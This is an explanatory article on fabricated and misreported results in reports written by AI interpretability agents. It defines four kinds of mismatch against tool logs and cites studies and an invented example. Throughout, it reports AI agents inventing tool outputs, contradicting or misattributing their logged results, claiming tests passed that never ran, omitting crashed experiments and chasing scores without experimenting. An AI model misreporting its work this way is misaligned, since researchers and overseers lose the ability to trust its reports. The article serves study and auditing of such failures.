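# Fabricated and misreported experimental results in reports by interpretability agents

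## How an interpretability agent runs experiments and writes its report

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes and which of its parts do the computing. They used to do all of this by hand, guessing what a part of the network did, designing an experiment, looking at the result and guessing again. An interpretability agent is a language model that does this work. It chooses experiments, runs them through software and writes a report that explains what the part does and cites evidence. The software keeps a log, or transcript, of every tool call the agent makes and every output it receives.

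Some reports by interpretability agents cite an experiment that the agent never ran, and some give a result that the agent's log contradicts. To understand how this happens, readers need to know what these agents study, what their experiments return, and who records what.

### Components, circuits and tools

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) treats these lists as a shared memory, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. Two kinds of component do this. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings over information from those with high weight. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms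 the numbers at each position separately.

A circuit is a group of such components that together carry out one task. For example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have traced this to a circuit of attention heads, some of which detect that John appears twice, while others copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

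Agents also explain the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts a model's activations (its internal numbers while it processes an input) into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope each stands for a single recognisable concept. Training does not label the features, so someone has to work out afterwards which concept each one represents. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAGE* that an autoencoder with 16,000 features needs 16,000 explanations. This is much of the case for automating the work.

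An agent reaches the network through a handful of tools.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | A prompt, a token position, an attention head | The weight the head puts on each token | Observation |
| Logit lens | A prompt, a token position, a component | The words that the component's output favours as the next token | Observation |
| Feature activation | A text or image, a feature or neuron | How strongly the feature or neuron responds | Observation |
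| Ablation | A prompt, a component | The network's prediction once zero or an average value replaces the component's output | Causal intervention |
| Activation patching | Two prompts, a component, a position in each | The network's prediction on one prompt with the component's output taken from the other | Causal intervention |

The logit lens applies a language model's final prediction step to a state from the middle of the network. In that step, the model normalises its last internal state, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a middle state h, the logit lens computes p = softmax(W · LN(h)), where LN is the normalisation and W is the matrix. The result is a ranked list of words, which is easy to read but also easy to over-interpret.

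Patching is the most informative of the five, and the hardest to interpret. Suppose one prompt ends "The capital city of Italy is" and another ends "The capital city of Germany is". The tool runs the first prompt but replaces the component's output at "Italy" with its output at "Germany" from the second. If "Berlin" becomes more likely, the component was carrying the identity of the country. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave their circuit-analysis agent written rules for interpreting such results. Under these rules, a fall in the probability of the right answer means that the component was supporting that answer, and a rise means that it was suppressing it. No change is ambiguous, because the component may have no influence or may have held the same relevant information in both prompts.

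Observations can suggest what a component does, but they cannot establish that the network depends on it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes components of an arithmetic circuit that look important through the logit lens but have little effect under intervention. So it matters a good deal whether a report's claim about patching rests on a patching run, because an agent that looked only at attention patterns has weaker evidence, even if its explanation reads the same.

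### From first guess to final report

An early, simple example of this cycle is *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), which built more than 2,000 small functions meant to resemble parts of a neural network and asked language models to work out what each one did. The agent could not look inside a function, so it could only issue a command to run it on inputs of its choice and read the output.

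In one published dialogue, GPT-4 investigates a function that gives any word a score between 0 and 1, with high scores for words related to a hidden concept. The agent begins without a hypothesis and tries six everyday words. "Car" scores 0.98 and the other five score close to zero. It tries six more words, mostly emotions, but also "bicycle", which scores 0.41, and "airplane", which scores almost zero. The agent then hypothesizes that the function responds to transport and picks words to test this. "Bus" scores 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. The agent narrows the hypothesis to ground transport and runs a last batch, in which "motorcycle" and "scooter" score well above "helicopter" and "submarine". It then stops testing and describes the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles, such as cars, buses, motorcycles and scooters.

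The hidden concept was road transport. The agent came close, and the examples it cites are real. But its report omits the train, a ground vehicle that scored 0.13. This was the only result in the log that could have distinguished road transport from ground transport, and someone who read only the report would expect trains to score high.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) applied the method to real networks. Its agent, MAIA, used GPT-4V, which can process images, to study neurons in vision models. MAIA designed its own experiments and wrote them as short Python programs. It could fetch the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly, generate new images from a text prompt, or edit an image (for example, by putting antelope horns on a horse) and see whether the response changed. The paper calls such edits causal interventions on the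 input. They show what activates a neuron, but not what the neuron does to the network's output, which is what a causal intervention on a circuit component would show. The paper also reports that MAIA still needed a person to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples.

SAGE runs a similar loop on sparse-autoencoder features. In one case, a feature had already been automatically labeled as responding to English contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested sentences containing "won't" and "don't", measured zero activation on both, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

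### Who writes the log and who writes the report

In all these systems, the language model only writes text, including requests that other software carries out. MAIA, for example, writes a program, and ordinary software executes it and adds the output to the conversation for the model to read. The software records these calls and outputs in the log, and the model cannot alter an output afterward.

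At some point the model stops requesting experiments and writes its report. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts, tells the agent to stop writing code once it is confident and to return a description in a fixed format. If it has not finished after 25 rounds, the software prompts it to conclude. The model writes the report as it writes all its text, by predicting what should come next given the conversation so far. That conversation includes the earlier tool outputs, which usually shape the report. But the basic design has no step that checks each number in the report against the log, so if the model writes 0.31 where the tool returned 0.13, the software passes the error on.

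Schwettmann and colleagues found that Llama-2, the weakest model in the FIND study, often invented a function's output without executing the function. In their printed example, the hidden concept is journalism. Llama-2 writes that it has run the function on a diverse set of words, lists the results (0.8 for "dog", 0.4 for "tree", 0.6 for "car" and 0.3 for "house"), and concludes that the function responds to physical objects. It does all this in a single message, before the software has returned anything. It also labels the made-up results "Response", the label its instructions reserved for real output.

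The researchers tried several system prompts to get Llama-2 to do the task properly. The best one told the model to analyse only outputs that the function had produced. Such an instruction may help, but it can't prevent the model from making outputs up. The paper doesn't count how often Llama-2 invented outputs. It gives the average number of exchanges between agent and function, which was 1.4 for both Llama-2 models, 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 for GPT-4. Those figures are consistent with Llama-2 skipping experiments, but they measure dialogue length, not the rate of fabrication.

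Stronger models of the time ran their experiments but could still misreport the results. In another printed dialogue, GPT-4 tests a numeric function on every whole number from −50 to 50. The output stays at 9.7 for a long stretch, then falls to 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8. An earlier call had returned 9.69995 at 0. GPT-4 then writes that, based on these results, the function falls between −6 and 0 and equals 0.7 everywhere above 0. The log contradicts this at 0, 5 and 6. Perhaps the agent lost its place in a row of 101 numbers. Schwettmann and colleagues rightly present the dialogue as an orderly procedure that ends in a not fully accurate explanation. It is also an example of misreporting that readers can check from the printed page. These models date from 2023, so their error rates (GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately) are weak evidence about agents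 today, but the arrangement that let the errors through has changed much less.

Some designs add steps between the experiments and the final text. SAGE uses the same model in several roles, and the role that reviews the evidence receives a summary of the hypotheses and their tests. The reviewer therefore receives any error in the summary as fact. MAIA has a tool for saving results to an "experiment log", but the agent chooses what to save, so it is closer to a researcher's notebook than to a log in the sense used here. Its successor SAIA, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), displays results in whatever format the agent chooses. If the agent's code computes a number but never displays it, the number does not appear in the outputs, and a later check of the report would have nothing to compare it with.

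### Test systems with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain what a given head in a real language model does, so it is hard to say whether an agent explained it correctly. Researchers usually get around this with planted ground truth, which means building the mechanism into a test system themselves. FIND did this with functions, and MAIA's developers did it with 85 synthetic neurons. Each neuron was built from an image-detection program instructed to respond to a chosen concept, such as stripes, or a dog only when there is also a leash. Human judges compared descriptions of these neurons with the true ones, and preferred MAIA's to those of an older, non-interactive method in 73% of trials and to those of human experts in 53%.

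Tracr does the same for whole transformers by compiling a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. One of its programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP layer marks each token as x or not x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. An agent studying this model has a definite right answer to find for both components.

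Compiled models, though, are much tidier than ordinarily trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own reserved part of the residual stream. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *InterpBench* with 86 transformers that have known circuits but more natural-looking weights. They trained each network to match its planted circuit under intervention. The training swaps a component's activation for the one it would have on a different input, makes the same swap in the circuit, and penalises the network when the two outputs differ. It also penalises the network when a swap outside the circuit changes the output, so that no other part of the network can perform the circuit's computation. Most of the 86 circuits come from Tracr programs. Khan and colleagues later used 84 of the 86 to build AgenticInterpBench, a test for agents.

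Planted ground truth can be used to check an agent's explanation, but not the evidence the agent reports for it. FIND scores an agent by running the code it wrote on test inputs, or by having a second model match its description to examples of the function's behaviour, and neither method checks the dialogue. An agent that guessed "road transport" and made up every score would pass. A known mechanism still helps an auditor indirectly, because it limits what a real experiment could have returned. If an agent reports that removing the MLP layer from the letter-counting model changed nothing, either the experiment was flawed or the report is wrong.

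### Why the evidence in a report matters

Few readers will open the log, because people use an agent to avoid reading that much output. The agent that Haklay and colleagues tested made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14 per component, and each call can return results for several prompts at once.

Researchers do act on what an interpretability agent concludes. In one experiment, MAIA examined 50 neurons of an image classifier that had learned to tell dog breeds partly by their backgrounds, and picked out 22 that seemed to respond to the dog itself. A classifier built on those 22 scored 84% on a test with the backgrounds switched, against 73% for the original. That test could confirm MAIA's choice of neurons regardless of what it had written about each one. An explanation of a single attention head in a working language model seldom comes with such a test. Without one, the reader has only the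 explanation and a sentence or two of evidence, such as how much patching the head lowered the probability of the right answer, and on how many prompts. If the agent never ran that patching experiment, the explanation is a guess, and the reader can't tell because a guess would sound just as plausible.

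## What counts as a fabricated or misreported result

To check a report, an auditor first identifies its experimental claims, which are statements that the agent ran a given experiment or that the experiment had a given outcome. The auditor then compares each claim with the log and judges it separately, because a report can contain both true and false claims. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an exchange in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 reported the numbers in its tables accurately but made up parts of its account of the experimental design, in the same confident tone. This is one anecdote, and the author caught the problem only by challenging inconsistencies in the account.

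### Four kinds of mismatch

A **fabricated result** is a reported experiment or number that has no source in the run. The word scores that Llama-2 invented in the FIND study are a clear example.

A **contradicted result** comes from a real experiment, but the reported outcome conflicts with the experiment's recorded output. GPT-4's false description of a numeric function in the same study is an example.

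A **misattributed result** is a number that the agent did produce but reports for the wrong experiment, metric, dataset or run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers in agent-written papers back to the agents' files. They found standard deviations reported as means and a baseline's score credited to the new method. One paper reported a "multiplier" of 1.57, but the only matching number in the agent's files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds.

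An **undisclosed omission** occurs when a report doesn't mention requested work that failed or that the agent skipped or cut short. The definition is limited to requested work because reports normally leave out most of what an agent does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final messages of coding agents with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message had four claims. Most of what the messages left out is harmless, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened, so the figure is not a rate of undisclosed omission.

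This definition does not cover selective reporting, in which an agent leaves out a result it obtained. In the FIND study, for example, GPT-4 finished testing "train" but did not report the word's low score. The rules for human researchers are broader on this point. *Research misconduct, responsibilities of institutions, office of research integrity (ORI)*, a policy page of the US National Institutes of Health, defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Its definition of falsification includes omitting results so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. An auditor who finds an omission like GPT-4's should note it separately.

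### Sorting a claim

Five questions, asked in order, sort a claim. The first "no" decides the label.

| Question | Label if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the agent call the experiment that the claim names? | Fabricated |
| 2. Did the experiment finish and return the kind of result reported? | Fabricated |
| 3. Does the reported outcome match an output in the log, allowing for rounding and simple arithmetic? | Contradicted |
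| 4. Is that the output of the experiment, metric, dataset and run that the claim names? | Misattributed |
| 5. Does the report state the claim's scope, including any requested work that is missing? | Undisclosed omission |

The order of the questions determines how mixed cases are classified. Suppose an agent reports an ablation it never ran and gives a number from its patching run. The claim counts as fabricated because the ablation did not happen. A study that labels numbers instead of experiments would classify the same error as a misattribution, so readers comparing two audits need to know whether each one labelled experiments or numbers. Question 3 also needs some judgement, because a short number such as 0.1 will appear in any long log by chance. An auditor should treat it as a match only if the agent could plausibly have taken it from there.

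If the report never mentions a requested experiment, the auditor has no claim to apply the test to, and has to compare the request with the log and then check what the report omits.

All of this assumes a complete log, which is not guaranteed. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by the software around coding agents and found 33 that would mislead a reader, mostly because the software had dropped tool calls. All but two came from one framework, SWE-agent. An agent that honestly reported a dropped call would fail question 1. Alfaqeeh and colleagues worked from the agents' saved files, and for a similar reason they do not treat a number with no source as proof of fabrication, because the agent may have computed it without saving it or quoted it from earlier literature.

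A complete log can also be misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested how agents respond when a tool's output misdescribes what the tool did. In cases about the scope of the tool's work, agents overclaimed in all 120 answers after misleading wording and in 9 of 120 after clear wording. A report that repeats a misleading output is false because of a fault in the tool, but it matches everything the agent saw and passes the test.

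### An invented example

The log and report below are made up for illustration. A researcher asks an agent what one attention head does in a model that completes prompts such as "The capital city of Italy is". The researcher requests attention patterns, patching and ablation, each on the same 20 prompts. The log holds three calls:

- **Attention pattern, one prompt.** At the last token, the head puts 0.71 of its attention on the country name.
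- **Patching, 20 prompts.** Swapping in the head's output from a prompt about another country lowers the probability of the right capital by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The probability falls on 12 prompts and rises on 8.
- **Ablation, 20 prompts.** The call ends in an out-of-memory error and returns no result.

The agent then writes a report of five sentences.

| Sentence in the report | What the log shows | Label |
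|---|---|---|
| "At the last token, the head puts 0.71 of its attention on the country name." | The right number, from one of the 20 prompts requested | Undisclosed omission |
| "Patching the head on 20 prompts lowered the probability of the right capital by 0.09 on average." | An average of 0.02; 0.09 is the standard deviation | Misattributed |
| "The probability fell on every prompt." | A fall on 12 prompts and a rise on 8 | Contradicted |
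| "Ablating the head lowered the probability by 0.15." | A crash and no output | Fabricated |
| "The head therefore carries the country's identity to the last token, where the model uses it to name the capital." | No single output to compare | An inference, outside the test |

The sentence about the average patching effect passes the first three questions, because the agent ran the experiment, the experiment finished and 0.09 is in the log. It fails the question about the metric, because 0.09 is the standard deviation. The mistake looks clerical, but the reported effect is more than four times the real one. The real effect is also no larger than its standard error, which for 20 prompts is 0.09/√20, or about 0.02.

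The agent could easily have reported the ablation accurately by writing "The ablation crashed," which matches the log. If the agent had left the ablation out of the report, that would have been an undisclosed omission. This is milder than inventing a number, but the researcher would still believe that the requested work went as planned.

### Wrong inferences, strong wording and lies

If the agent corrected its first four sentences and kept the fifth, every experimental claim would match the log, but the conclusion would still rest on one attention pattern and a patching effect close to zero. That would be a wrong or unsupported inference from correctly reported data. It may be as harmful as a misreported result, but the reader has the numbers and can object.

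Eulig (2026), in *Position*, describes a real case from physics. Coding agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by when their light reached a simulated detector. Three of the five agents with an open-ended brief measured how much of the light came early, relative to the length of each event, and found a larger share for electrons at close range. The measurement was correct, but the agents wrongly concluded from it that electrons produce a sharper first burst of light. When Eulig recomputed the same events with a fixed window of one nanosecond, muons had the larger early share, 0.37 against 0.17 for electrons.

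*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) also lists misread figures and descriptions of experiments that never took place as separate problems with agent-written papers. The writing agent produced such descriptions even though it had explicit instructions not to include them.

Overconfident wording is harder to separate from misreporting. If the agent had written that patching "sharply" lowered a probability that fell by 0.02, the log couldn't settle whether that drop was large enough to be called sharp. The practical rule is to test the parts of a sentence that the log could refute (numbers, directions, counts, which experiment was run) and to judge descriptive words such as "sharply" separately. The same rule applies to generalisations. "The head does this for all countries" is an inference that may go beyond the evidence, whereas "we tested all countries" is a claim about the experiment,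 and is false if the agent tested only 20.

A result can be fabricated without being a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false with the intent that the listener accept it as true. A log of tool calls records neither belief nor intent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that announced "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running a test. They decline to call this a fabrication in the sense of an invented action, because the agent may well have believed it had reached the state it reported. Under the definitions used here, it is a fabricated result because no test run produced it, regardless of what the agent believed.

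### Leaving intent out

Whether a human researcher has committed misconduct depends partly on their state of mind. Under the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), a US finding of misconduct requires that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, and acting knowingly means being aware of it. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so carelessness alone is not enough. Honest error is not misconduct. Under the office's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), committees should check whether the mistake was scientifically plausible, whether it happened only once and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct it.

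Little of this applies to an agent. Committees look at emails, drafts and interviews. An agent can answer questions about its conduct, but its answer is more generated text, which needs checking as much as the report does. Committees may also count it against a researcher when every falsification supports the same hypothesis. All four mismatches in the invented report favour the agent's explanation, but a model might also produce this pattern by continuing a conversation in which that explanation had already been proposed.

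*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception without reference to intent because the field has not settled whether, or how far, it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. The paper compares this to the difficulty researchers face when studying animal behaviour. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) also leaves intent out of its definition, and counts a claim as overclaiming when the agent's own context contradicts it.

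With these definitions, two auditors with the same log should usually assign the same label, without having to work out what the model believes. The definitions also cover errors that matter to the reader whatever their cause. If a reported ablation never ran, it can't support the explanation, whether the agent was careless or deceptive.

One drawback of these labels is that "fabricated" sounds like an accusation, when here it means only that the source is missing. The labels also group together cases that call for different remedies. An agent that lost track of which calls had succeeded may need better record-keeping, while one that knew the ablation had crashed and hid it would be a much more serious problem, since it might also hide things that no log records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly treat fabrication as a question of intent that calls for detection and sanction, and misattribution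 as a matter of reporting discipline that better tools could fix. Misattribution accounted for about four in five of the unsupported numbers in their sample.

A misreported result can also come from indifference to truth, rather than honest error or lying. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index of this indifference, based on how closely a model's statements follow its internal beliefs. A lying model's statements consistently contradict its beliefs, while an indifferent model's statements have little relation to them. Indifference resembles recklessness more than fraud, and it may be the more natural suspicion when an agent fills a gap in its report with a plausible number. Testing for it requires an estimate of what the model believes, which comparing the report with the log does not supply.

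### A right explanation with false evidence

An explanation can be right when the evidence reported for it is false, or wrong when that evidence is true.

| | Evidence matches the log | Evidence does not match the log |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation is right** | A sound report, if the evidence is also strong enough | A guess or a memory with invented support |
| **Explanation is wrong** | An honest failure, such as the misread light in the particle detector | Failure on both counts, such as Llama-2's account of the journalism function |

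Suppose the head in the invented example came from a test system with planted ground truth, and the agent's fifth sentence correctly described the head's planted role. The report would get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the explanation, even though the log supports none of the other four sentences as written. An agent could therefore score 80% on such a benchmark with any rate of fabricated evidence from zero to 100%.

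An agent could reach the right explanation without running experiments. It might guess well, since a small circuit allows only a handful of plausible explanations, or it might recall published work. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, about the circuit that completes the "Mary and John" sentence, it listed the attention heads and their functions without running anything. Their agent ends each run with a description of the component and a brief summary of the key evidence, but the judge model scored the explanation by matching it to published ones. An agent that recited the literature and invented the summary could therefore have scored well. The researchers did not find that their agent did this, and its accuracy dropped once they had scrambled the tool outputs heavily enough.

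*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, checks separately whether the agent's log supports each claim and whether outside sources show it to be true. For one configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 14.78% of claims were true but had no support in the log. Outside sources can confirm a share price that is missing from the log, but they can't confirm that an agent ablated a head on 20 prompts, because the log is the only record of whether it did.

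Inventing evidence for a correct explanation is harmful even though the reader ends up believing something true. A researcher who sees an agent report experiments and get the right answer comes to trust the same style of report on later components, in a network whose mechanisms nobody knows. The agent's guesses and memories are least reliable there, and there is no planted answer to check them against.

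### Rates per claim and per report

How common these errors seem depends on whether a study counts false claims or reports that contain them. If each report makes n claims, a share p of all claims is false, and errors are independent, the share of reports with at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten claims per report and 5% of claims false, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40% of reports.

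If each report makes ten claims and 5% of all claims are false, anywhere from 5% to 50% of reports could contain a false claim. The share would be 5% if every claim in the affected reports were false, and 50% if no report had more than one false claim. Errors are probably not independent, since a crash early in a run can make several claims in the same report false.

A low error rate per claim can still leave errors in many reports. Across the 18 configurations in AgenticFinBench, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, which the benchmark defines as absent from the log and refuted by outside evidence, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of responses contained at least one such claim. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) graded papers written by nine agents against lists of integrity checks, which cover more than false claims. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.77% of the checks, but only 11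 of its 15 papers (73.33%) passed all of them. The benchmark averaged about 18 checks per paper. If failures were independent, that pass rate would leave about ten of the 15 papers clean, which is close to the observed 11.

Even within one report, the fabrication rate depends on the denominator. The invented example contains one fabricated result, which is 25% of its experimental claims, 33% of the experiments in its log, and 100% of the experiments that crashed.

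## Skipped, failed and misread experiments in tests of interpretability agents

As of December 2026, no published study seems to count how often interpretability agents make false experimental claims. Researchers have instead recorded the skipped experiments, crashed code and misread measurements that tend to come before such claims. An agent can still report any of these honestly, so the figures in this section are not fabrication rates.

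### Eighty-four circuits with known answers

The most detailed record comes from AgenticInterpBench, which Khan and colleagues published in June 2026. Its 84 small transformers with planted circuits contain 163 components (120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads). The researchers left out InterpBench's two versions of the "Mary and John" circuit because an agent might remember the published answer.

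The agent receives five examples of a model's inputs and outputs, and a list of the components in its circuit. It gives each component one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property of a single token, and writes a sentence about what the component does. It must also work out what task the whole model performs.

Khan and colleagues built an agent for this called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which studies one component at a time. HYVE plans an observation, writes and runs code for it, and summarises the result in plain language. It proposes a hypothesis based on that summary. It then plans and runs a test, which must include at least one causal intervention, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to prefer "refute" when the result is ambiguous. If it refutes the hypothesis, it proposes another.

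In one published run, HYVE studied the first MLP layer of the letter-counting model. It found that the layer's output for x was very different from its outputs for other letters, which barely differed from one another. It correctly guessed that the layer detects x, then tested this by replacing the output for x with the output for another letter, and vice versa. The swaps had normalised effects of about 0.97 and 0.99, close to a complete switch. The loop worked as intended in this run, and a report citing the patching result would have described an experiment that HYVE actually ran.

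Khan and colleagues ran HYVE on four language models.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components with the right role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits with the right task description | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code calls that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
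| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Hypotheses that fully followed from the observation | 94% | 94% | 94% | 41% |

Two judge models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. The last two rows come from human ratings of only 17 components, and the raters agreed only moderately on what counts as a sound test plan.

GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code calls crashed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but designed weaker tests. Most of the errors were ordinary coding mistakes: the agents got array shapes wrong, misused the supplied helper functions, or miscounted positions because of the marker that opens each input. Code with a miscounted position can also run without an error and return the wrong number, which the agent may then report accurately.

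The range of 52% to 93% is the share of code calls that ran without crashing. HYVE gets up to five attempts at each stage, so a crash followed by a working version loses no evidence. If GPT-5.4's crashes were independent, all five attempts would fail in only about 2.5% of stages (0.48⁵). The real share was probably higher, since Khan and colleagues found that many of its validation attempts failed at execution. Presumably the same misunderstanding often caused several crashes in a row. The rates also aren't very stable. When the researchers ran a subset of 31 circuits three times, Gemini averaged 64% instead of 80%. None of these figures measures how an agent described its crashes afterwards.

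The ratings in the last row are more relevant to misreporting, because a human rater judged whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's preceding observation. For the three proprietary models, the hypothesis fully followed in 16 of 17 cases, while Qwen often added details that its observation didn't support. But the observation was the agent's own summary of its output, so if an agent misread an activation and reasoned consistently from the misreading, its hypothesis would still be rated as fully following.

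### What happens to a hypothesis that fails

HYVE tries at most three hypotheses per component. If it finds no support for any of them, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on to the next component. It has already marked that hypothesis as refuted, either because an experiment went against it or because no experiment produced usable evidence.

The later stages need an explanation as input, so they receive the tentative one. One stage assigns the role tags, and another writes the description of the whole circuit. The printed instructions for both stages call their input "validated hypotheses", and those for the last stage add that all components "have been validated and classified". The instructions have no separate place for tentative hypotheses, so a hypothesis that failed three rounds of testing appears in the same list as those that passed, with nothing to mark it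 as tentative unless the software adds a warning to the entry.

In Khan and colleagues' chart of unresolved components, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the fewest, GPT-5.4 left the most among the three proprietary models, and Qwen left many.

HYVE's final description of a component is one sentence about its role. It doesn't cite any experiment, so it can't contain a fabricated or contradicted result. Leaving out the requested intervention is an undisclosed omission if the intervention never ran, and selective reporting if it ran and refuted the hypothesis. In both cases much of the fault lies with the output format, which gives the agent no place to report either outcome.

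False claims could more easily enter earlier, at the end of the validation stage. HYVE must then answer "support" or "refute" and summarise the tool results in two or three sentences, even if all five attempts crashed. Its instructions don't offer a "no result" option, though it could still write that the code never ran. Khan and colleagues did not compare these summaries with the outputs, so we don't know how often HYVE disclosed such failures. They recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers, but HYVE's final output does not ensure this.

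Testing improves the explanations, but an agent could skip every causal test and still get a respectable benchmark score, so the problem would be hard to detect from scores alone. In a further experiment, the researchers removed the validation loop and passed HYVE's first hypothesis straight to the later stages. For GPT-5.4, the share of circuits with the right task description fell only from 63% to 60%, and the quality of component descriptions fell from 0.46 to 0.45. For Gemini, the share with the right task description fell further, from 83% to 69%.

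### Explanations without a causal test

HYVE's workflow requires it to run interventions. To see what an agent does without that requirement, Khan and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same information inside Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. They ran it on 31 circuits with 55 components and inspected its actions by hand.

| What Claude Code did | Cases | What the claim "ablation confirmed this role" would be |
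|---|---|---|
| Performed a causal intervention | 15 | True only if it ran an ablation and the output agreed |
| Relied on observation alone | 12 | Fabricated |
| Inferred the task from the examples, without loading the model | 4 | Fabricated |

In 16 of 31 cases, the agent explained a circuit without any causal test, and in four of those it never looked inside the network. Its task descriptions were right as often as HYVE's, about 77% of the time, although HYVE did better on the individual components. The tie makes sense, because someone who sees a few inputs and outputs can often guess that a model is counting the letter x, but can tell much less about which attention head does the counting.

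These counts show that many explanations were untested. The inspection covered what Claude Code did and not what it reported, so the counts don't show whether it claimed to have tested them. An agent that wrote "I inferred this from the examples" would have reported its work accurately. Even failing to mention the missing tests might not count as an undisclosed omission, because the comparison deliberately withheld from Claude Code the workflow that tells HYVE to intervene.

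The counts show only that Claude Code claimed a causal intervention without performing any in between 0 and 16 of the 31 runs (0% to 52%). That range is too wide to be much use, and it leaves out false claims in the other 15 runs, where the agent could have misreported a real intervention or claimed a second one it never ran. As an example of such false claims, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *MechEvalAgent*, mention an agent that claimed ablation studies its code did not contain.

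Agents also skip causal tests when they have a tool for them. For the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that explains sparse-autoencoder features. One of its tools is for steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes to see how the text changes. They estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are best explained by such effects on the output. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, rarely used the tool, and they attribute this to a scoring method that gave no credit for what steering revealed.

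In one of Parkhamchuk and Payne's runs, the agent spent five rounds testing four theories about a feature, then rewrote its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% higher score without doing another experiment. In several other runs, it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. A report from such a run could be less accurate than the run's log without misstating any results. Parkhamchuk and Payne measured how well explanations predicted a feature's activity, but did not check claims about experiments.

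### Misread measurements

An agent can also run the right experiment and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Khan and colleagues saw this when they moved HYVE from their small test models to a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained language model. Four of the ten components look important through the logit lens but have little effect on the model's output. Removing one of them, the last MLP layer, lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

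Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best-rated explanations on the small models, had one correct, two partly correct and seven wrong. It often treated a component's position or logit-lens signal as proof that the component caused the answer. These are wrong inferences, and Gemini may still have reported the underlying observations accurately.

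The loop corrected an error of this sort in Claude's work on one attention head. HYVE first proposed, based on the attention pattern, that the head was a main carrier of the third number. Ablating the head did not change accuracy, so HYVE rejected this explanation and proposed that the head was a backup, needed only when two other heads are missing. It then found that removing all three heads lowered accuracy more than removing only the other two.

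*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tests a different skill, finding which of the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms. The agent writes its own test sentences. For each sentence, a tool returns either the most active features or the activation of features that the agent has chosen. The agent then submits the number of one feature as its answer.

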